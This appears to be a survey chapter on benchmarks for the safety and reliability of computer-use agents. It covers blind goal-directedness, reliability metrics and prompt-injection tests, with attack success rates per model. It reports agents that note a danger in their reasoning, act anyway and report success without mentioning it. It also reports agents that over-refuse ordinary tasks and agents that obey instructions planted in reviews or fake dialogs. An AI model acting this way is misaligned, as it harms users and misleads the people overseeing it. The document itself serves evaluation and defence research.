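Nine models from 2025 or earlier showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of runs on average and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of blind goal-directedness, at 63.3%, while GPT-5 reached 85.5%. Again, these are not everyday rates, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably brought out the behaviour. Prompting the models to consider safety and context, or to pause and reflect, reduced the behaviour but left substantial risk.

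*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) uses clear, achievable requests, which avoids the possible objection that some of the instructions above would also trip up a hurried person. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took 40 tasks that their agent could already complete in OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks. They kept the instructions and changed the environment to create 45 new tasks, each with a safe way to finish. For example, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser now also holds history from other sites. Deleting everything satisfies the original grader, but an added check tests whether the other sites' entries remain.

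Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.2% of these tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. Because it completed every task, a benchmark that checked only the YouTube entries would have recorded no failures. It did worst on tasks where it risked overwriting or deleting something. With only 45 tasks, the sampling error is about ±14 percentage points, and the model is now several generations old.

Having a second model check each action before the agent took it made little difference, as the share of unsafe completions fell only to 33.3%. The second model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without the check. In a separate test, it classified 79.9% of individual actions correctly, but only half of those from runs of the altered tasks.

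Later models still cause such side effects. XLANG Lab ran checks on part of *OSWORLD 2.0* with models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It describes one agent that uploaded a project to GitLab with a secret access key in one of the files. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. We can't tell from these examples how common such harm is.

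SEAM, the test in which two harmless pages together reveal a danger, such as a hot tub booking for a pregnant woman, provides the best evidence on what causes carelessness. Zhou and colleagues logged every page the agents opened. The general-purpose, non-proprietary models opened the page with the decisive fact about the person in at least 99.3% of runs that led through it, so they rarely failed because they lacked information. They often detected the problem, too. In 81–87% of the harmful runs by one version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent wrote down the conflict in its reasoning and then confirmed the booking. It usually reported success without mentioning the danger.

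The location of the warning made a large difference. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the harmful booking in 58.3% of runs when a colleague's email stated the danger outright, but in 14.4% when the user's own instruction quoted the same sentence from the colleague. Zhou and colleagues also replaced safety limits with spending limits, such as a cap of £250 on a tour. When the cap appeared only on screen, the agent exceeded it in every run without extended reasoning and in 92.6% of runs with it. The agent therefore reads both safety and spending constraints on one screen and fails to apply them on another, though it does slightly better when someone could get hurt.

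OS-Harm, which Kuntz and colleagues published in 2025, covers a wider range of causes of harm. According to Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, it tests deliberate misuse, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model itself. Shayegani and colleagues note that it uses language models to grade agents because fixed rules cannot cover everything an agent might do.

The table shows where the causes appear in the other benchmarks. Error and carelessness are often hard to tell apart, because a script can detect that the agent deleted a file but not whether it misclicked or acted without thinking.

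| Benchmark | User asks for harm | Agent errs | Agent is careless | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-WebAgentBench, by Levy and colleagues | Requests that conflict with company rules | Invented details | Acting without the required consent | GPT-4o |
| RiOSWorld, by Yang and colleagues | 238 tasks | Misclicks on pop-ups | Trusting phishing pages | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
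| MobileSafetyBench, by Lee and colleagues | Openly unethical requests | Not separated | Sharing private data | GPT-5 |
| BLIND-ACT, by Shayegani and colleagues | Not the focus | Wrong guesses | Main subject | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 |
| OSGuard, by Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan | Not tested | Not separated | Main subject | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| SEAM, by Zhou and colleagues | Not tested | Not the focus | Main subject | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-sol |

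### Private data in screenshots

An agent can expose private data without posting it anywhere. Many harnesses send each screenshot to a model on a company's servers, including any messages, names and account numbers on the screen. Software on the user's device could mask these first, but it would have to find them and leave visible any that the task needs, such as the name of a friend the agent has been asked to message.

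*GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could identify private information in screenshots. It used 241 agent trajectories with 4,080 screenshots from Android phones and PCs. People marked each private item and recorded its category, how risky it was and whether the agent needed it for the task. The models then had to do the same.

On average, the models correctly judged whether a screenshot contained anything private 89.0% of the time on Android and 63.3% on PCs. They correctly located 52.9% of the private items on Android and 13.5% on PCs. When they also had to get the category, risk and necessity right, the figures fell to 8.8% and 0.6%. PC screens are probably harder because they have more text and more overlapping windows.

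These results from GUIGuard-Bench show how well models recognize private information, but the benchmark does not measure how often agents disclose it. To count as finding a phone number, a model had to transcribe it almost exactly and draw a box that closely matched the one a human drew. An imprecise box is a problem for masking because part of the number may stay visible, but a model that draws poor boxes might still avoid posting the number.

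Wang and colleagues also masked private items and compared models' plans with and without the mask. A model judge scored the similarity from 0 to 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its plans most consistent, and on Android the proprietary models came close to the pass mark of 3. The models planned from recorded screenshots without acting, so we don't know how many tasks they would have finished.

### Agents too weak to do harm

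An agent can have a low rate of harm because it is careful or because it is too weak to reach the hazard. Let e be the probability that an agent reaches the hazard, and h the probability that it does harm once there. The measured rate of harm is e × h. Suppose a weak agent reaches the hazard in 10% of runs and does harm in 80% of those, while a strong agent reaches it in 90% and does harm in 20% of those. The weak agent's rate is 8% and the strong agent's is 18%. Yet the weak agent is four times as likely to do harm once it reaches the hazard, and its rate will rise if a better model gets it there more often.

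In several of the tests, an agent appeared safer because it was less capable. WebVoyager, one of the three agents in ST-WebAgentBench, completed 12.8% of tasks overall and 10.3% without a violation. It broke a rule in about a fifth of its completed tasks, half the share of the other two agents. Levy and colleagues say this is because it rarely reached the points where the rules apply. In BLIND-ACT, the small model Llama-3.2-11B carried out the undesired action in 17.7% of runs, the lowest rate of all nine models, although it intended to in 88.8%.

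An agent that refuses everything also has a low rate of harm. Phi-4 refused 67% of the high-risk tasks in MobileSafetyBench, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But it also refused 73% of the low-risk tasks and completed only 3% of them, so it was not distinguishing risky tasks from ordinary ones.

Benchmark designers have found several ways around the problem. OSGuard uses only tasks whose original versions the agent can complete, which rules out general incompetence as an explanation for the results, at least for that agent. RiOSWorld and BLIND-ACT score intentions as well as outcomes, although this requires a model to judge what the agent meant to do. The matched harmless tasks in MobileSafetyBench and SEAM seem the most useful, because they also reveal excessive caution.

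Incapacity and caution still affect the strongest models' results. In SEAM, Claude Opus 5.5 made no harmful bookings when the danger was apparent only from combining information across screens, and made them in 0.2% of runs when a colleague's email stated the danger. It completed 78.4% of the harmless versions and stopped without booking in 20.9%, so its caution prevented about one legitimate booking in five. Claude Opus 5 at its high reasoning setting completed only 41.8% of the harmless versions and never finished in 34.4%. Both models did harm in at most 0.2% of runs, but Opus 5.5 would be far more useful to a user.

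### Simulated stakes and rare disasters

Sandboxes let researchers observe an agent's misbehavior without causing real losses. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), which tests agents on harmless-looking instructions, describes a typical setup with isolated virtual machines, invented passwords and financial records, and replicas of phishing sites. This makes the tests ethical and repeatable. But an agent that can tell an invented bank account from a real one may treat them differently, and a sandbox test can't detect that difference. It also can't show whether the user would have caught the mistake in time or whether the bank would have returned the money.

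The checks also cover only the harms that someone thought of in advance. In OSGuard's YouTube task, scripts check that the other browsing history is intact, so an agent that preserved it but changed the browser's privacy settings might pass. They can also be too strict. ST-WebAgentBench checks whether the agent asked for consent by comparing its message with a set wording, so an agent that asks clearly in different words may get a violation. The simulated user approves every request, so the benchmark doesn't test what the agent does when the user refuses.

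Most of these scores also weight trivial and severe breaches equally. In the completion-under-policy score, skipping one confirmation lowers an agent's score as much as wiping a database. A developer could reduce the total number of breaches by fixing many small faults while leaving the worst one in place.

The tests are too small to rule out rare but severe harm. Claude Opus 5.5 made no harmful bookings in about 450 runs where no single screen stated the danger. If the runs were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, at 95% confidence. The real limit is higher because the runs reuse 150 underlying scenarios. At a rate of 0.7%, an assistant that handled 10,000 equally dangerous bookings would hurt 70 people. A far smaller share of real bookings is dangerous, but SEAM does not measure that share.

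Most sandbox pages also load promptly and stay still. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added ordinary nuisances, such as pop-ups and slow loading, to web and phone tasks. Most of the agents used GPT-5.5, and one used Claude Opus 4.8. The agents completed fewer tasks and their combined safety score fell, although no one was attacking them.

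## Repeated runs and deliberate disturbances

An agent that orders the right dishwasher pump today may order the wrong one tomorrow, given the same instruction. Language models generate text partly at random, pages load at varying speeds, and one odd click can change the rest of a run. A benchmark that runs each task once can estimate the average success rate well if it has enough tasks, but it can't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same few tasks from one that occasionally fails on all of them. Benchmark pages are also usually tidier than real ones. Some researchers have therefore run each task several times, or deliberately disturbed the screen to see what fails.

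### Success every time

Suppose a user has an agent place the same grocery order every week, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task. The probability that eight orders in a row go right is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

Another agent might always succeed on half of its tasks and succeed 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is also 90%, but its probability of succeeding eight times in a row on a randomly chosen task is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8⁸, or 58%. For a third agent that always succeeds on 90% of its tasks and always fails the rest, that probability is 90%. A benchmark that runs each task once would give all three agents about the same score.

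This probability is called pass^k: the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k separate runs, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then work out the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten and k is 3, 84 of the 120 possible sets contain no failure, which gives 70%. Cubing 0.9 would give 73%, and this shortcut is too high on average.

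Many developers instead report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs. That suits a programmer who can try several drafts and keep the one that works, but not someone whose agent pays for something on every attempt. The two measures can differ widely. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports that a strong agent running GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of desktop tasks, but all ten times on only 36%. On about 42% of tasks, then, the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so a single run could have shown either result.

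Pass^k measures success over repeated runs of the same task. If a user instead gave each of the three agents above eight different tasks picked at random, each agent would have a 43% chance of completing all eight. The distinction between repeated and different tasks matters most for routine jobs, where a user can learn which ones the agent always gets right and delegate only those.

### Why agents fail at tasks they can do

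Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three possible reasons why an agent that can do a task sometimes fails at it. Chance may affect both the model and the computer it operates. The instruction may be ambiguous. The agent may also choose a different plan each time, and some plans may work better than others. They ran each of OSWorld's desktop tasks three times in each setting.

To compare two settings, they looked at the same tasks in both. McNemar's test uses the number of tasks that became reliable, meaning that all three runs now succeed (b), and the number that stopped being reliable (c):

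χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If 30 tasks improve and 10 get worse, χ² is 10, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. If 120 improve and 100 get worse, the net gain is still 20 tasks, but χ² is only 1.8. A second test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank, also detects partial progress, such as a task that goes from one success in three to two.

One experiment reduced randomness in three smaller open models by making them always pick the likeliest next word and by making their calculations independent of whatever else the server was processing. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Results still varied between runs. UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded in 29.0% of runs but solved only 20.5% of tasks every time. The remaining variation presumably came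 from the desktop, where a window that opens half a second late gives the model a different screenshot. Making the agents reuse a plan written in advance brought Qwen's share back up to 21.9% but lowered UI-TARS-1.5's to 16.9%.

The other experiments used larger models. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in all three runs. An asterisk marks a significant change from the original setting by McNemar's test.

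| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen in two of the three runs | 41.6% | 55.7%* | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6%* | 67.3%* | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that the attempt failed | 55.7%* | 66.8%* | 49.6%* |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2%* | 70.6%* | 63.4%* |

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 a lot and Claude less. Kimi succeeded in significantly more runs, but the rise in the number of tasks it solved every time was not significant. One original instruction was to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet using Google Scholar. The clearer version specified the file's location, the order of the six columns, which citation figures to use and which paper to list.

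A language model wrote these versions after reading the grader's code, and people made a few corrections. Some of the gain may come from telling the agent what the grader checks for. A real user might have been satisfied with a different paper by LeCun. But users do leave such details out, and an agent that guesses differently each week is unreliable even if the grader is too strict.

For GPT-5 and Claude, one clear instruction worked at least as well as up to five retries without an explanation. Retries with an explanation worked best for all three models, but the explanations came from a simulated user who knew how the grader had marked the work. A real user would have to spot the mistake first, and an agent can't take back an email it has already sent.

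Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested the effect of planning by giving each agent the clearer instructions along with advice drawn from its earlier successes and failures. After two rounds, GPT-5 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude dropped from 67.3% to 63.2% after one round and recovered to 66.2% after two. They suspect this is because Claude often works by writing code. The advice came from descriptions of what changed on the screen, where the effects of code may not show.

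The study doesn't quite establish that unclear instructions matter more than chance, since the experiments on chance in the model used small models and those on instructions used large ones. All of these models are now old. Claude Opus 4.8 scores higher on OSWorld, but its score is an average, so it doesn't show how many of the tasks the model would solve every time.

### Four measures of reliability

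Pass^k covers only part of what people want from a reliable agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed a broader list of criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They scored 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

In both of their benchmarks, the model calls software tools instead of operating a screen. They took 165 questions from GAIA that require web searches, code and files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench set at a simulated airline's customer service desk. The scores therefore leave out misplaced clicks and shifting pages, but the formulas would work just as well for GUI agents.

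| Dimension | Question | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)² |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does it know when it has failed? | 1 − (1/T) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)² |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity |

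T is the number of tasks, and pₜ is the agent's success rate on task t, measured here over five runs. For task i, cᵢ is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, for consistency of results. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth scores a perfect 1. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so this score is of little use without the success rate. The overall consistency score also depends on whether the agent performs similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money. Most models chose similar kinds of action on each run but varied the order.

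To test robustness, Rabanser and colleagues made a fifth of tool calls prone to faults, renamed data fields, and reworded the instructions with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% under these changes scores 0.9, the ratio of the two. Most models coped well with faults and renamed fields, but some did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded.

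The predictability score is based on how confident each model said it was after finishing a task. A model that succeeds on 90% of tasks and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.91, even though its ratings don't show which tasks failed. If it instead reported 95% after successes and 30% after failures, it would score 0.99, and the user would know which tasks to check. On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at identifying failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

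The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare but serious harm. If safety made up a quarter of the score, a drop in safety from 1 to 0.975 would lower the total by only about 0.006, and a gain of 0.025 in consistency would cancel the loss. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement.

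The safety score has the same weakness to a lesser degree. An agent that breaks a rule in 5% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, gets 1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. One that breaks a rule in 2.5% of tasks, with a severity of 1.0, also gets 0.975 (1 − 0.025 × 1.0). On the scale used here, exposing personal data typically counts as 0.5 and destroying data as 1.0, so over 1,000 tasks, 50 leaks would count the same as 25 destructive errors. A company might prefer the destructive errors, but only if it had good backups. Rabanser and colleagues also report frequency and severity separately, and anyone choosing an agent needs both figures.

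Their best-known finding is that reliability has risen far less than accuracy. Over two years of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely improved on GAIA.

Part of this gap follows from the formulas. If an agent's success rate on every task goes from 10% to 50%, its consistency of results falls from 0.64 to zero, because it used to fail almost every time and now fails half the time. Pass^k would rise for the same agent, since it increases whenever the success rate on any task does. Two of the three robustness measures also had little room to rise because they were already close to their maximum. The finding is still a useful warning that a more accurate model may not be steadier, but it doesn't mean that users of newer models see as many failures as before.

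### Pop-ups, odd layouts and lost taps

Content unrelated to the task can also distract an agent, even when nobody designed it to mislead. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) added such content to simulated screens in *Caution for the Environment*, and it sometimes distracted even the most powerful models they tested.

Later tests disturb live software while the agent works. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) applies one of 24 kinds of disturbance to each of 116 phone tasks. Eight kinds change how the screen looks, for example by turning it sideways or enlarging the text. Six interfere with the agent's actions, as when a tap does nothing or an app freezes. The other ten are interruptions such as adverts, permission requests and message notifications. The task and the grader stay the same, so the difference from an undisturbed run shows how much the disturbance affects the agent's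 performance.

Liu and colleagues tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and report that disturbances lowered success rates by 13 to 36 percentage points. They measured the six GUI-Owl models both with and without disturbances and found losses of 13 to 25 points. For the two UI-TARS models, they took the undisturbed scores from the developers' own paper, which may have used a different set-up. This makes the reported range less reliable, because one of these two models accounts for the 36-point loss. The other lost only about 7 points, which is outside the range.

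Changes to the screen's appearance hurt performance most consistently. Models seem to learn where buttons usually are, and when the layout shifted, they tapped the old position. Many then kept tapping the same empty spot, in extreme cases dozens of times, until they ran out of steps. Shrinking the display was especially harmful and cut the GUI-Owl models' average success rate on the affected tasks from 59% to 13%.

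Interruptions affected some models much more than others. In one run, GUI-Owl-32B had to record an audio clip when a security pop-up appeared. It tapped through to the security settings and never returned to the recording. Other agents closed the pop-up correctly but then resumed at the wrong step or announced that they had finished. Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to the agent losing track of its goal, because the same agent had completed the task without the pop-up. But they ran each task only once in each condition. The repeated runs on OSWorld show that an agent can fail on a second attempt even without a pop-up, so the pop-up may not have caused every failure.

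A message notification was the most harmful single disturbance, cutting the GUI-Owl models' average success rate from 73% to 13%. Every score behind those averages is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that only five tasks had this disturbance. With so few tasks, the ranking of individual disturbances is unreliable, and dark mode even appeared to help one model.

Interference with the agent's actions usually did the least harm, because agents tend to try again when nothing happens. Some failed to notice and carried on as though the tap had worked. The settings were also mild. The phone ignored 8% of taps in one kind of disturbance and delayed 15% of them by a second and a half in another, whereas a sideways screen could affect a whole run. Harsher settings might have changed the order. (The same failure patterns led to a method for helping agents recover.)

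### The strongest models under disturbance

The AndroidReality models are small, and a better model might close the pop-up and continue. Wu and colleagues used stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in RealGUINoise, which has 172 web tasks, 35 phone tasks and 42 kinds of disturbance. Their seven agents completed between 14% and 79% fewer tasks when disturbed.

The best of the GPT-5.5 agents, Self-Operating Computer, completed 85.6% of web tasks on normal pages and 71.4% on disturbed ones. Another, WebVoyager, fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. Both phone agents completed 40.0% of tasks under normal conditions, but with disturbances one dropped to 25.7% and the other to 8.6%. They used the same model, so the difference must come from the harness or luck, and it amounts to only six of the 35 tasks.

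The clearest effect on Claude was reduced safety. The share of its runs without an unsafe action fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, the largest drop among the web agents. This made unsafe runs about 15 times as common. On phones, safety scores fell from 100% to 80.0% and 54.3%.

The completion figures understate how unreliable the agents became, because Wu and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as completed if any run succeeded (pass@3). If a disturbance reduced an agent's chance of success from 90% to 60% on every task, its pass@3 would fall only from 99.9% to 93.6%, but its pass^3, the chance that all three runs succeed, would fall from 73% to 22%.

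Agents had only ten steps per run, and closing a pop-up uses one, so some agents may have run out of steps on tasks they could have finished. People completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within ten steps, but they may need fewer steps than agents do. AndroidReality set a looser limit, allowing 20 times as many steps as a person needs.

The two benchmarks seem to disagree about which disturbances matter most. In RealGUINoise, visual changes did the least harm, reducing completed tasks by 16%, compared with 35% for delays and interruptions. This may be because some of its visual changes hardly mattered, such as turning the page grey, and the models it tested were much stronger. The benchmarks agree that notifications are harmful. In RealGUINoise, when a call or pop-up notification appeared on the phone, the agents failed every task they had completed without it, though this result is again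 probably based on a handful of tasks.

Wu and colleagues also compared the sequences of actions that agents took on normal and disturbed pages. Even when both runs succeeded, the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other averaged 81% of the length of the undisturbed sequence. Some of that difference would also appear between two undisturbed runs, given how much agents vary the order of their actions.

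### How often real screens misbehave

Researchers chose every one of these disturbances, along with its strength and timing. Their tests can show that an agent is fragile, but not how often a user will see it fail. That depends on q, the share of real runs that meet a disturbance:

expected success = (1 − q) × normal success + q × disturbed success

In AndroidReality, the largest GUI-Owl-1.5 model succeeded on 67.7% of tasks without a disturbance and 43.1% with one. If one run in 20 is disturbed, the model's expected success rate is 66.5%, a barely noticeable drop. If half are disturbed, it is 55.4%. Neither benchmark measured how often disturbances occur, and both tested each disturbance separately, although a real phone can show an advert, a notification and a frozen app within the same minute.

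The mix of disturbances matters too. The 4-billion-parameter GUI-Owl-1.5 model lost 25 points to changes in the look of the screen and only 2 to interruptions. The 8-billion-parameter version lost 14 and 26. The smaller model would hold up better on a phone full of adverts, and the larger one on a phone with unusual display settings. (The larger one still completed more tasks in both cases.)

Engineers who certify aircraft parts or reactor controls face the same problem, but they can usually describe the conditions in which the equipment will operate. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent has no such fixed conditions, because it may encounter any website and any instruction. Records of real failures don't solve this problem on their own. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) observe in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that these records rarely include how much the system was used, so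 a hundred reported failures could come from a thousand runs or from a million.

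## Tests with a hostile party on the screen

Testers add pop-ups and frozen apps to websites and phones to imitate accidents. To measure how well an agent resists prompt injection, they imitate an attacker. They plant hostile content in an environment they control, give the agent an ordinary task and check whether it follows the instructions in that content.

### The parts of an attack test

In the dishwasher example, the user's task is to order the pump, and the planted content is the customer review addressed to AI assistants. The attacker's goal is to get the agent to send the order history to an outside address. The check is a script that searches the test account's sent mail for a message to that address. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the script finds such a message.

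A second script should check whether the agent ordered the right pump, because an agent can serve the user and the attacker in the same run. A user who receives the pump has little reason to look through the sent mail. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents still finish the user's task during a successful attack, using a set of 83 attacks on phone agents across 12 apps. The measurement covered attacks that stole information or made unauthorised changes, on tasks the agent could normally do. An agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro finished the user's task in 68.1% of the successful attacks, compared with 46.4% for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small open model. More capable agents may therefore make attacks harder to notice.

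The success rate also depends on what counts as success. In 44 of the attacks, the hostile content was text in an email, message, post or shop listing, and scripts mostly checked for a concrete result, such as a sent message or a changed file. The other 39 showed a fake dialog box in a tampered app and counted as successful as soon as the agent tapped "Accept". The dialog boxes succeeded 89–96% of the time and the text 78–82%. Jin and colleagues suggest that agents mistake the boxes for genuine system prompts, but a single tap is also easier to get than a sent message.

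Some of the text attacks aimed only to stop the agent from finishing the user's task, and the script counted these as successful if the task failed. GUI-Owl failed 73.5% of its tasks without any attack, so some of the attacks counted as successful may not have caused the failure. A script can also miss a successful attack if the agent obeys the attacker but isn't capable enough to finish what the attacker asked for. Jin and colleagues had a language model read the trajectories to catch such cases.

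### 0% and 78.6% for the same model

In February 2026, Anthropic published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 in several kinds of environment. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts per scenario, even without safeguards. In a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

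The two surfaces were tested with different attackers, although VentureBeat described this as moving "that same attack" from one to the other. The older GUI test's attacker had a 0% success rate against the previous model, Opus 4.5, so Anthropic had commissioned a stronger one from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The older attacker also had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, while the stronger one reached 78.6% against the same model on the same kind of surface. Screens may still be harder to defend than code, but this comparison can't show by how much.

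The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs only one success. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would have a 90% chance of succeeding within 12 attempts and would almost certainly succeed within 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts is lower, at 78.6%, because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Anthropic's percentages are all consistent with 14 scenarios, the number it reports for a later version of the test. If so, the attacker succeeded in 11 scenarios and failed all 200 attempts in each of the other three. A buyer therefore can't calculate the 200-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate and would need to ask for both. If there were only 14 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval around 78.6% runs from about 52% to 92%.

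An attacker who adapts succeeds far more often than one who reuses existing attacks. Jin and colleagues compared the two at the same points in the same tasks. Attacks taken from existing benchmarks, with the details filled in, succeeded 6.8% of the time against the Gemini agent and 34.5% against GUI-Owl. An automated attacker that could revise its text over up to 15 trial runs, after seeing how the agent reacted, succeeded 85.1% of the time against both. Some of the increase comes from having more tries. A tester who used only the existing attacks would have concluded that GUI-Owl was five times as vulnerable as Gemini, and would have missed that a persistent attacker could usually defeat either.

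Safeguards can change a result as much as the model does, but they can also interrupt honest work with false alarms, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 in a browser with two versions of its protective classifiers. Attacks succeeded in one of 389 scenarios (0.26%) with the older version and in three (0.77%) with the newer one, but the newer version raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic.

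### Opus 5 and the other developers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports much lower attack success rates than for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The table gives Anthropic's results for three models with extended reasoning on. A scenario is "broken" if at least one attempt succeeded. Each scenario had 200 attempts in coding and general computer use, and 10 in the browser.

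| Model and surface | Success per attempt, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use through a GUI | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, browser | 0.29% | 2.06% | 0.77% (extended reasoning off) |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use through a GUI | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
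| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use through a GUI | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The rows for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from the same tests, so the improvement between them is real. The rows for Opus 4.6 come from older tests and can't be compared with the rest. For the browser, for example, Anthropic replaced the 389 scenarios used for Opus 4.6 with 129 environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers. The attack success rate per attempt is over 100 times higher for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.6, but this doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is more vulnerable, because the two models faced different attacks.

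Attacks on Opus 5 in computer use succeeded 0.54% of the time on average, or in about 15 of 2,800 attempts. But all the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. An attacker in the real world would look for tasks that resemble that scenario.

The row for Opus 4.8 with safeguards shows how noisy such small tests are. Anthropic's probes, which inspect incoming content for planted instructions, cut the attackers' success rate per attempt from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight. The effect of extended reasoning differed by surface. Turning it off made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable in coding (17.44% of attempts instead of 7.03%) and less vulnerable in the browser (17.8% instead of 31.5%).

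The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlighted the zero in the last row. That result required "auto mode", in which the probes work alongside a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. It's strong evidence that the product resists prompt injection in that mode, but 129 scenarios without a successful attack are compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. Anthropic describes attackers who refine their text against the model but doesn't specify whether they could refine it against auto mode. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had said the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

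A result of zero with safeguards also shows little about how the model behaves without them. VentureBeat points out that companies using Anthropic's models through its API don't automatically get the browser products' protections. For those companies, 3.70% is the closer estimate, though their software will differ from the harness Anthropic tested.

The same publication compared what four developers had disclosed by late May 2026. Anthropic gave rates for four surfaces, including computer use and the browser. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google claimed greater resistance for its Gemini 3 models but gave no rates. Meta published results for its protective software, not for a model operating a screen. The software reduced successful attacks on a public benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. Of the four, only Anthropic had published figures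 that apply to GUI agents, though the comparison predates OpenAI's GPT-6 models. Anthropic has continued the practice. It tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for prompt injection in September, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a November card that also has a section on prompt injection.

OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If that is the share of attacks that failed, 3.7% succeeded, which is coincidentally also Opus 5's rate in the browser without safeguards. OpenAI tested connectors using attacks it already knew, while Anthropic's attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 browser environments. Comparing the two models would require running the same attacks on both.

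The Gray Swan indirect prompt injection benchmark does this. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several developers. It has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, in which attackers try to make the agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money. From a public competition, the organisers collected attacks on frontier models and kept 1,130 that worked on several of them. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

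| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

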